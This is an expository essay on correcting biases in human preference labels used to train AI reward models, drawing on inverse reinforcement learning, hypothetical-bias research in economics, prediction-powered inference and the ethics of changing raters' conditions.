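When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether that would work here, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as they do. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. In a third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do.

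*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a practical version of the person who never makes a mistake. An analyst can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it.

A rule that favours short programs also gives a sensible account of someone's values almost no advantage over an account with the opposite values. Reversing the sign of everything the person wants, and then reversing it back in the planner, adds only a few symbols to the program.

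Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what counts as rational, which people disagree about between cultures and even with their own earlier answers. Someone could get around the theorem by designing a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like reversing a sign, have short programs.

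### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people don't systematically choose the opposite of what they want, which rules out the perverse chooser. To decide between the cake lover and the tempted fruit lover, a developer has to assume something about cravings, for instance that a craving the person regrets is a bias.

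In a later post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a plausible starting guess about what people want is of little use, because nearly all the difficulty is in the rule that links behaviour to preferences. People know their own preferences imperfectly and choose with biases, but nobody can calculate with that description until someone specifies the imperfections and biases. A precise but false rule can be dangerous. A system that assumes people choose roughly what they want could give someone heroin and treat the requests for more as proof that the person likes it. A commenter replied that a system treating the person's preferences as fixed would have no reason to rig the evidence this way, although it could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

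Evidence about how a person made a decision can help show what they wanted when the decision alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet from Bob, an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. These motives are opposites, and only the details of her reasoning would distinguish them. A developer can similarly record whether a rater read both answers to the end or checked the sources, though interpreting these records takes further assumptions.

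Observing the same person under different conditions also helps. Suppose a person chooses cake over fruit 80% of the time when the cake is at the front of the counter, and 60% of the time when the fruit is there. If the front position adds the same amount to either food, it adds 0.49 points, and the person prefers cake by 0.90 points apart from position. But a craving for sugar that is equally strong in both arrangements would still look like a preference.

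Similar results exist for more complicated behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that an analyst can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, from their behaviour in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects. Observing people who plan different distances ahead can reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future. Both results require assuming a particular rule for how people choose.

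Passive records may not be enough to correct biases in feedback. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), an observer who only watches cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one whose rewards are on a different scale. The observer can identify some biases that depend on what users believe by deliberately changing the feedback users receive. A developer who plans to correct labels afterwards therefore has to arrange some of the collection in advance, for instance by showing the same answers at different lengths or in different orders.

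Another kind of judgement can supply information that comparisons lack. Some reward models estimate both the average quality of an answer and how much opinions of it vary. Doubling both estimates leaves the prediction for every comparison unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine their scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two extra yes-or-no labels can determine it, one for whether an answer's quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. These labels would not reveal a hurried rater's preference for long answers, though, because the rater would favour long answers in the labels too.

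### Learning the bias from data

Researchers who distrust handwritten lists of biases have tried training a neural network to learn the biases along with the preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. Each type also had a version whose choices were partly random.

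Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then also tried assuming either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans nearly perfectly. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adapt to the biased behaviour.

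The table shows how much reward the simulated person would get, on average, from a system that acted on the inferred preferences.

| Method | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume good planning with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias without that starting point | 2.6% |

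Without a starting assumption, the method was almost useless, as the theorem suggests. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network could only approximate the planning calculation. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned versions about 87%. The exact calculation also recovered 97.5% for overconfident people, although it ignored their overconfidence. When the overconfident people also made their choices partly at random, it recovered only 8.7%, while the learned versions still recovered at least 79%.

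Developers could apply the assumption of known goals to the known-answer items described earlier, learn how raters depart from the right answers, and correct other labels accordingly. This works only if raters show the same bias on the other items. Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks. A rater who overrates long answers to factual questions may not overrate long poems.

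### Wrong and right models of a bias

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

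Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how well an observer could infer preferences from the behaviour of simulated people whose preferences were known. The simulated people were optimistic, short-sighted, averse to losses or biased in other ways. When the observer treated them as making only random errors, the inferred preferences were sometimes less accurate than its guess before seeing any behaviour. In many cases, the observer did much better by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

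When the observer's model was correct, most types of bias made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. For example, Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who could have any of four sets of preferences about speed and safety. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer learned nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. From this behaviour, the observer learned about as much as it would from ruling out two of the four sets.

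Noise is similarly useful in the Bradley–Terry formula, because the size of the gap between two answers can be estimated from how often a noisy rater chooses the better one. A rater who always chooses the better answer does so whether it is better by 0.1 points or by 3, but a rater with β = 1 chooses it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

Chan and colleagues concluded that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them act rationally. This favours correction, but they did not test the comparison. Idealised conditions don't have to make anyone perfectly rational, since a developer may only need raters to stop skimming. Chan and colleagues also concede that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it.

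Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a model of human behaviour must be to infer people's preferences correctly. They first showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost exactly right about a person in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

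Their second result covers better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error of the choice model

The choice model's error is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities for each action are from the actual ones. The number c is larger when choices distinguish more sharply between possible preferences. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred preferences. The result requires choices to respond to preferences in a regular way. For example, someone who already chooses chocolate over vanilla must not switch to vanilla when they come to like chocolate more. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

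Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. That estimate was a single number, whereas a reward model has to capture many preferences. They also assumed that enough correct data would identify one set of preferences, which sets aside the problem of the cake.

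*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later looked for the exact conditions under which each standard choice model tolerates a given kind of error. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to act well, as new raters might be. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring such people's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

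### An AI judge that weighs each label

Most of this work concerns actions in simulated worlds. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, applied the idea to the labels that train language models. Instead of one β for the whole dataset, they gave each label its own:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply β falls as D rises. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, β is 0.98 for a label with a D of 0.1 and 0.02 for a label with a D of 0.9.

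Suppose three biased labels favour one answer and one sound label favours the other. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. Lowering β to 0.1 for every label only stretches the scores, so the same answer leads by 11 points. A uniformly low β treats the bias as random noise, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error in labels but learn systematic error. If β is instead 0.02 for the biased labels and 0.98 for the sound one, the sound answer scores more than 3 points higher.

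The judge assesses the rater's chosen answer, whereas the filter described earlier removes inconsistent raters. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with the Linda problem. Readers learn that Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and most then think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A correct answer to such a tricky question is a valuable label and should keep its full weight. The researchers also tried a version that considered only whether the question invites bias, but it did no better than a fixed β.

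Their main test used a dataset of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They paired the least biased answer in each case, which they counted as correct, with the most biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The judge was a small language model. They used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find where its verdicts tended to be wrong, so that they could reverse them. They also tested values of k and θ and chose 30 and 0.40, which best separated correct from biased answers. With these values, a label with a suspicion of 0.5 gets a β of only 0.05.

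They trained a reward model on the weighted labels, used it to train a language model, and tested that model on new cases. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

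Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as 1. The method also improved a second language model, from 45.8% to 60.0%. It barely changed the first model's score on a separate test of truthfulness. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, a model trained with the judge was right 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for models trained with fixed values of β. It was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

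Much of this success is due to the judge. When biased and sound labels are equally common, the labels contain no information about which answer is correct, so the whole gain over a fixed β must come from the judge. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs on separate questions, almost the same as the trained model's 82.7%. When biased labels outnumber sound ones, the labels favour the wrong answer on every question. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so training on the judge's verdicts alone might have worked as well. Real raters are right more often than these simulated ones, so their labels could add information that a judge lacks.

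The method depends on whether the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by no more than 1 point. A developer would need to measure how often the judge recognises each bias. A judge that shares the raters' bias would leave the biased labels at full weight.

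All the questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct, so they could calibrate the judge, choose k and θ, and measure the result. Questions about tone or tact have no such answers. If someone chose cake over fruit, the judge would have to decide whether they liked cake or were only tempted by it, and that decision is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann proved unavoidable. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they limit the method to errors that psychologists have documented. For labels about taste, a developer would have to rely on the comparison with careful labels described earlier.

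## Choosing between the two remedies or combining them

Economists have tried both remedies side by side because their surveys have a similar problem. People usually say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real, a gap called hypothetical bias. Penn and Hu analysed 131 studies of this gap in *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018). On average, people said they would spend about twice as much as they did (Crane, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, 2018). The gap matters most for things that nobody sells. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, lawyers had to put a monetary value on protecting Alaska's animals and plants.

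Economists can warn people before they answer or adjust the answers afterwards. The warning, a script known as "cheap talk", explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks respondents to answer as if the money were real. The usual adjustment is a certainty follow-up, in which people say how sure they are of each answer and the economist counts an unsure "yes" as a "no". Penn and Hu call these approaches "ex ante" and "ex post" in *Comparing Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2018).

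### Warning people before they answer

Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, tested the warning in more than 70 sessions. Participants earned money in a trading game, then voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a good cause. In some sessions the vote was real, and everyone paid if a majority said yes. In others, participants only imagined the vote, and some of these groups first heard a five-minute script about hypothetical bias. The table shows the share who voted yes.

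| Cause | Real vote | Imagined vote | Imagined vote after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying land for conservation in Georgia | 25.3% | 42.6% | 27.0% |
| A guide to polluted well water in Albuquerque | 29.7% | 46.4% | 34.5% |
| Protecting rainforest in Costa Rica | 48.9% | 68.3% | 48.5% |
| Walking and cycling paths in Atlanta | 24.5% | 21.6% | not tested |

The warning brought the imagined votes close to the real ones for all three causes that needed it. Practice also helped. After people cast an imagined vote and then a real vote on one cause, their imagined votes on a different cause did not differ significantly from real ones. Some groups were small, with only 33 people hearing the warning for the rainforest cause, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

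The Atlanta paths had no hypothetical bias, and Cummings and Osborne could not explain why. An economist who had studied only the other three causes might have subtracted 17 points from the support in every hypothetical vote. That correction would have been accurate to within three points for those causes, but it would have put support for the paths at about 5% when actual support was about 25%.

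*Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Taylor and Cummings, 1999) made the method widely known, but later results were mixed. *Is Cheap Talk Effective at Eliminating Hypothetical Bias in a Provision Point Mechanism?* (Murphy, Stevens and Weatherhead, 2004) lists experiments in which a shortened script had no effect or made the bias worse, and one in which the script worked on novices but not on experienced trading-card dealers. In the paper's own experiment, students could contribute between $3 and $30 towards signs on a nature trail. When the payment was real, 3% agreed, compared with 32% when it was imaginary. The warning removed the gap for larger sums, but at $3 or $6, half of the students who had heard it still said yes, compared with 11% of those who had to pay.

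A warning may also wear off. Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019), in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, asked Ohio residents to choose repeatedly between policies for reducing pollution in Lake Erie. Cheap talk made people pay more attention to price at first, but the effect faded as they made more choices. Raters may label hundreds of items in a day, so a developer who warns them about a bias towards long answers should probably repeat the warning.

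### Discounting unsure answers

Karen Blumenschein and colleagues compared both remedies with real purchases in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias* (2008). They offered people with diabetes a pharmacist-run diabetes management programme. Some could actually buy it, while others only said whether they would, and more people said they would buy it than did. Cheap talk did not close this gap, but counting only the yes answers from people who were "definitely sure" did.

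The wider literature also favours the adjustment. Crane reports that cheap talk closed 41% of the gap across the studies that Penn and Hu analysed, and the certainty follow-up closed 99%. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), Penn and Hu combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20%. The two estimates for cheap talk are consistent. For example, if people say $20 but would pay $10, a 20% reduction gives $16, which closes 40% of the gap.

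The certainty follow-up succeeds partly because the economist can choose how sure a person must be for a "yes" to count. Suppose that 40 of 100 people say they would buy something, but only 20 of a similar 100 people do buy it. Of the 40, 12 rate their certainty at 10 out of 10, eight at 8 or 9, ten at 6 or 7, and the rest lower. Counting only ratings of 8 or more gives the right figure of 20, while a cutoff of 6 gives 30 and a cutoff of 10 gives 12. In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023), Penn and Hu confirm that the method works better than cheap talk but can overcorrect.

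### What a real purchase can settle

Economists could make these comparisons because they had observed real payments. Without the purchases in the example, nobody could tell whether 12, 20 or 30 was correct.

Payments are an imperfect standard too. Murphy and colleagues write that nobody can know a person's true preferences in such an experiment, so they assume real payments reveal them. But people may pay more because someone is watching, or less because they expect others to cover the cost. Wuyang Hu told Crane that the "real" spending in these studies deserves some scepticism because it happens in an experiment.

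For raters, the known-answer items described earlier can replace purchases as the test of whether a warning or a correction leaves fewer mistakes. On questions of tone or tact, the nearest substitute is a careful label, which the developer has to accept as the standard without evidence that it is right. So a correction that matches careful labels on tone is only as well justified as the choice of conditions that produced them.

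The certainty follow-up also depends on two conditions that may not hold when raters compare answers. In the surveys, economists knew that the error was towards "yes", and the mistaken answers came mostly from people who were unsure. A rater who chooses answer A but is unsure might really prefer A or B, so a developer can give the label less weight but has no reason to reverse it. Raters may also be confident in their biased judgements, as the hurried group in the stock-picking experiment was in its mistakes.

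### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

A developer can use both remedies in one dataset. If quick judgements predict slow ones well enough, a few careful labels could make many ordinary labels usable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, using about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

In one task, people judged statements about quantities, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg", without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web. In both tasks, they gave a probability and then had two chances to revise it. The three stages lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds for the quantities, and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for the political statements.

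The researchers then trained algorithms to predict people's final answers. To imitate a project with a small budget for slow judgements, they hid all but about 3% of the final answers from the algorithms, along with most of the second-stage answers. They measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities. On the questions about quantities, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. The best algorithm reduced it to 0.098 with all the final answers and to 0.112 with about 3% of them, so it kept about two thirds of the improvement. On the political statements, the corresponding errors were 0.137, 0.123 and 0.127.

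Evans and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their dataset was unsuitable for testing the idea, for three reasons:

- Quick and slow judgements were too similar. The slow ones were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so there was little for an algorithm to learn about how thinking changes an answer.
- They could not distinguish differences between people from noise. The best two thirds of participants may all have been equally skilled.
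- They had fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, too few for an algorithm to learn from the wording which ones people find hard. The best algorithm ignored the wording and relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not predict anything about a question that nobody had answered.

They recommended using tasks in which extra work keeps improving the answer, and collecting far more data from each person. Asking everyone for a quick answer first may also have made the judgements more alike, since the headline experiment described earlier suggests that a hasty answer can impair a later one. A better design would have different people give the quick and slow judgements, or at least have some people give only slow ones.

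The slow judgements were hard to collect. Paid workers in a pilot study could answer 50% to everything or look up the quantities, and the team found it hard to design a payment scheme that discouraged both, so they recruited volunteers for the main study. The team also asked volunteer researchers how useful particular machine learning papers were for their own work, a question with no answer key, but collected too little data.

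### Using careful labels to correct the average

Predicting every slow judgement is hard, but a developer may only need to know how far ordinary labels are off on average. In *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed how to combine a few reliable measurements with many of a machine learning model's predictions. One of their examples estimates how much of the Amazon rainforest has disappeared. A model can classify satellite images of thousands of places, but people can check only some of them. The researchers use the checked places to measure the model's average error, then subtract it from the model's estimate for the rest.

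The method's margin of error is valid however bad the model is, because a worse model only widens it. The method works the same way if hurried raters make the "predictions". It also needs no theory of why their judgements are wrong, which avoids the problem that different models of a bias can fit the same choices.

Three conditions still have to hold. First, the careful labels must be free of the bias, because any error they share with the ordinary labels stays in the result. Second, the developer must choose the items for careful judgement at random, or at least know each item's chance of selection and adjust for it. If careful raters saw only the items on which ordinary raters disagreed, the developer would measure the bias on unusual items and apply that estimate to all the others. Third, the items must resemble the ones the developer wants to know about, because an estimate of bias from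 short factual answers may be wrong for long essays.

### A budget of $4,000

Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters would prefer a new version of a chatbot to the old one if they judged carefully, and the true figure is 50%. Ordinary labels cost $1 and careful ones $20. Ordinary raters prefer the new version 62% of the time because its answers are longer, so their bias is 12 percentage points.

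With $4,000, the developer can buy 4,000 ordinary labels. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.8 points. The estimate will almost certainly fall between 60% and 64%, and the developer will be confident that the new version is better. The same money buys 200 careful labels, which have no bias but a standard error of 3.5 points. That estimate will usually fall between 43% and 57%.

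To combine the two kinds, the developer can do the following:

1. Collect ordinary labels on 900 randomly chosen comparisons, for $900.
2. Choose 155 of these comparisons at random and have other raters judge them carefully, for $3,100.
3. Calculate how much more often the ordinary labels favour the new version on those 155 comparisons. The long-run figure is 12 points.
4. Subtract this from the share of ordinary labels that favour the new version on the other 745 comparisons. On average, this gives 62 − 12 = 50%.

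The standard error of the result is:

√( p(1 − p)/M + (d − b²)/n )

Here p is the share of ordinary labels that favour the new version, M is the number of comparisons with only an ordinary label, and n is the number with both kinds of label. d is the share of comparisons where the two kinds disagree, and b is the bias. The first term is the noise in the ordinary labels, and the second is the noise in the measured bias.

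Suppose the two kinds of label agree on 84% of comparisons. In 14 of every 100 comparisons, only the ordinary rater favours the new version, and in two only the careful rater does, which gives the bias of 12 points. The combined estimate then has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/745 + (0.16 − 0.12²)/155), or 3.5 points, so it is no more precise than the estimate from the 200 careful labels alone.

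If ordinary and careful labels agree on 94 of every 100 comparisons, and five of the six disagreements go one way and one goes the other, the bias is 4 points. The developer can then buy 1,260 ordinary labels and 137 careful ones, and the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Getting the same precision from careful labels alone would take about 390 of them and cost about $7,700.

| What the developer buys | Standard error | Remaining bias |
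|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ordinary labels | 0.8 points | 12 points, or 4 if agreement is 94% |
| 200 careful labels | 3.5 points | none |
| 900 ordinary and 155 careful labels, 84% agreement | 3.5 points | none |
| 1,260 ordinary and 137 careful labels, 94% agreement | 2.5 points | none |

Even at 94% agreement, careful labels take more than two thirds of the money. Ordinary labels are so cheap that buying a thousand already makes their noise small, which leaves the size of the bias as the main uncertainty.

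Two refinements make the combination more precise. The calculation above leaves the ordinary labels on the 155 carefully labeled comparisons out of its average of ordinary labels. Including them, so that the average covers all 900 comparisons, lowers the standard error at 84% agreement from 3.5 to 3.2 points. A later version of the method, PPI++ (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), also adjusts how much the ordinary labels count. The developer starts from the careful labels' average and adds only a share of the information from the ordinary ones. Here the best share is about 72%, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points. If the ordinary labels were useless, the best share would be zero, and the developer would use only the careful labels.

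Simply pooling the two kinds of labels would leave most of the bias in place. With 900 ordinary labels at 62% and 155 careful ones at 50%, the combined average is about 60%.

A small bias may not be worth correcting. If the bias were below about 3.4 points, the 4,000 ordinary labels would typically come closer to the truth than the 200 careful ones. But a developer can't know that the bias is this small without some careful labels.

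### The same correction in training

A developer training a system needs more than one average, because the bias may differ between kinds of answers. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), Xia, Xia and colleagues apply the correction to training. In their setting, an AI judge supplies many cheap labels and people supply a few good ones. AI judges have their own biases, such as favouring longer answers, the answer they see first, or answers from models similar to themselves.

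Their main method changes direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Training of this kind minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the language model's probabilities fit the labels. Xia and colleagues correct this number:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss on the shared items using AI labels − loss on the shared items using human labels)

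The shared items have both human and AI labels, and the part in brackets measures how much the AI judge's errors distort the loss. If the human-labelled answers came from a different language model, the method gives more weight to those that resemble the AI-labelled answers.

Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The part of the limit that depends on human labels shrinks as the number of those labels grows and as the AI judge agrees with people more often. As in the budget formula, a low rate of disagreement makes each careful label more useful. The proof assumes that every answer the model might give had a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled data. If training leads the model to write in a style that nobody has judged, there are no human labels to base the correction on.

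In most of their experiments, the researchers took datasets with labels they treated as correct, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and restored the correct labels on 20% of the items. They compared their method with training that treated all the labels alike and with training on the correct labels for every item. The table shows how often an AI evaluator preferred the trained model's output to a comparison text.

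| Task | All labels treated alike | With the correction | Correct labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows don't test the correction of a shared bias, because reversing labels at random only adds noise. A 73% preference for B would shrink to about 55%, but B would still be preferred. In the last row, a small language model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one stood in for the human raters. The two agreed on only 62% of items. A weak judge can make systematic errors, so this row gives better evidence. The correction helped, though it closed only about 60% of the gap to training on the larger model's labels. But the larger model also evaluated the results, and no people took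 part in this test.

None of the comparisons includes a model trained only on the 20% of items with good labels. The experiments therefore show that correcting the bias is better than ignoring it, but not that the cheap labels were worth using. In the budget example, their value depended on how often the two kinds of label agreed.

When Xia and colleagues applied the correction to a related training method, giving extra weight to the human labels usually improved the results further. On one summarisation task, when the trained models wrote summaries with more randomness, the corrected method won 67.8% of comparisons. The extra weight raised this to 73.1%, but an older training method with no correction for bias won 74.6%. The choice of training method can evidently matter as much as the treatment of bias.

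### What should decide the split

Whether to combine careful and ordinary labels depends on both their relative price and how often they agree. The more expensive careful labels are, the more useful it is to supplement them with ordinary ones. If careful labels cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones, the simple four-step combination is better than buying only careful labels once the two kinds agree on about 80% of items. The threshold rises to about 85% if careful labels cost 20 times as much, and to about 94% if they cost five times as much. Refinements like PPI++ lower these thresholds.

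The hurried readers in the study by Wen and colleagues, who were right less than 60% of the time, would not have met any of these conditions. A developer with that task should buy only careful verdicts, even at about six times the price of hurried ones. Fact-checking short sentences might be different, since quick and slow checks will often agree.

The developer does not know the rate of agreement in advance, and so should first buy both kinds of label for a small random sample. Fifty items would cost about $1,000 in the example, and the careful labels would count towards the final total. If the true rate is 84%, the sample estimate would typically be within about five points of it, which is enough to rule out 60% but not to distinguish 84% from 90%. The developer should therefore buy the rest in stages and adjust the split as the estimate improves. Small departures from the best split matter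 little. With 84% agreement, 1,018 ordinary labels and 149 careful ones also give a standard error of 3.5 points.

When ordinary labels cost nothing, as users' clicks do, the developer should collect as many as possible and spend all the money on careful ones. The 200 careful labels that $4,000 buys then give a standard error of 2.7 points at 84% agreement, compared with 3.5 for the same labels without the clicks. But people choose when to click, and the comparisons they choose may differ from the rest. The developer therefore has to draw the items for careful judgement at random from all the conversations. The developer also has to know what a user would have clicked on each item, which is often impossible.

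How well the developer understands the bias also affects the split. If raters' only fault is a known preference for length, the developer can adjust the labels for it, as described earlier, without paying for many careful ones. A small sample of careful labels would be enough to check the adjustment. The developer can also combine the two corrections by first adjusting the ordinary labels for length, then using careful labels to remove whatever bias is left. If the adjustment raises agreement with careful labels from 84% to 94%, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points at the same cost. If the adjustment is badly wrong, the careful labels still remove the error on average, but the result is less precise.

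A single average can also hide biases that differ between groups of items. Ordinary raters might overrate long answers by 2 points on factual questions and 22 points on requests for advice. Subtracting the average of 12 points from both would leave each wrong by 10. Correcting the two groups separately means dividing the 155 careful labels between them, which raises the standard error for each group to about 5 points. With ten groups, it would be about 11 points, and a correction would often add more error than leaving a bias of 4 or 5 points alone. The developer should therefore make separate corrections only for a few groups, where there is good reason to expect the biases to differ.

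Raters cannot judge some answers reliably even under ideal conditions. Whether advice about a divorce was good, for example, may not become clear for years, however rested or well informed the rater is. The developer then has to assume a size for the bias, and should try several. If 62% of ordinary labels favour one way of answering and the developer is confident that the bias is at most 10 points, at least 52% would still favour it after correction. If the bias could plausibly be 15 points, the corrected share could be as low as 47%, so the labels do not show which answer people would prefer under better conditions, and buying more of them at $1 each will not help.

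## What may be done to a person to obtain better judgements

Developers can get better judgements by improving the conditions in which raters work, but some ways of doing this also change the raters. Giving them twenty more minutes to read barely changes them, whereas showing them a film clip to calm them, or giving them a pill to keep them alert, alters the people whose judgement the developer wanted to know. Correcting judgements afterwards leaves raters as they are but overrules some of what they said, which can wrong them in a different way.

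### From a tea break to a drug

The table orders five interventions by how far they reach into the rater.

| Intervention | Does it work through the rater's own reasons? | Can the rater know about it and refuse? | Does it wear off? | Would the rater endorse it afterwards? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hardship (breaks, pay, time) | It helps the rater to use them | Yes | Yes, when the hardship returns | Almost always | The rater and the developer |
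| Informing | Yes, if the facts are true and fairly chosen | Yes, but only before learning the facts | Rarely | Usually | Mainly the developer and the system's users |
| Training in a way of judging | Partly, since a rater can follow a rule without accepting it | Yes, though refusing may cost the job | Slowly | If the rater accepts the rule | The developer, and the rater if the skill is useful elsewhere |
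| Inducing a mood | No | Only if the developer announces it | Usually within hours | Hard to tell, since the mood can affect the answer | The developer |
| Giving a drug | No | Yes in principle, but refusing may cost the job | Depends on the drug | Hard to tell while the drug is working | The developer, while the rater bears the medical risk |

The order is only a rough guide to how much justification an intervention needs. Coffee is a drug, for example, but few people would object to a vendor providing it.

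Raters deserve rest and decent pay whether or not these improve their labels. If an experiment found that exhausted people judged as well as rested ones, that would not justify exhausting them. Pay is harder to defend when it pressures people. For example, a large bonus for reading violent material may lead someone short of money to accept work that harms them.

Information influences raters through their own reasoning, but whoever selects the information still steers their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose by health instead of taste. A briefing that lists the factual errors in two answers may likewise lead raters to neglect tone.

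Training can lead raters to give labels they do not endorse. In the driving game described earlier, people trained to choose by points mostly followed that rule without fully agreeing with it. Those labels reflect the developer's rule, so presenting them as the raters' own preferences would be misleading.

Some researchers deliberately draw on painful feelings because they expect better judgements. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asked people to label social media posts written to seem plausibly hateful and invited them to describe their own experiences of marginalisation. Several described discrimination, insecure immigration status or hostility to their religion. A research ethics board approved the study, and participants earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour and could withdraw at any time. The researchers limited the length of the exchange, ended it with a wind-down step, and did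 not press anyone who gave short answers on sensitive subjects.

They acknowledge that the design imposes this burden on purpose, and they want anyone who uses it at scale to account for workers' emotional labour, which a budget comparing $1 labels with $20 labels leaves out. Workers who agree to read offensive posts have not necessarily agreed to recall their own mistreatment, so a developer who copies the method should ask for consent to both.

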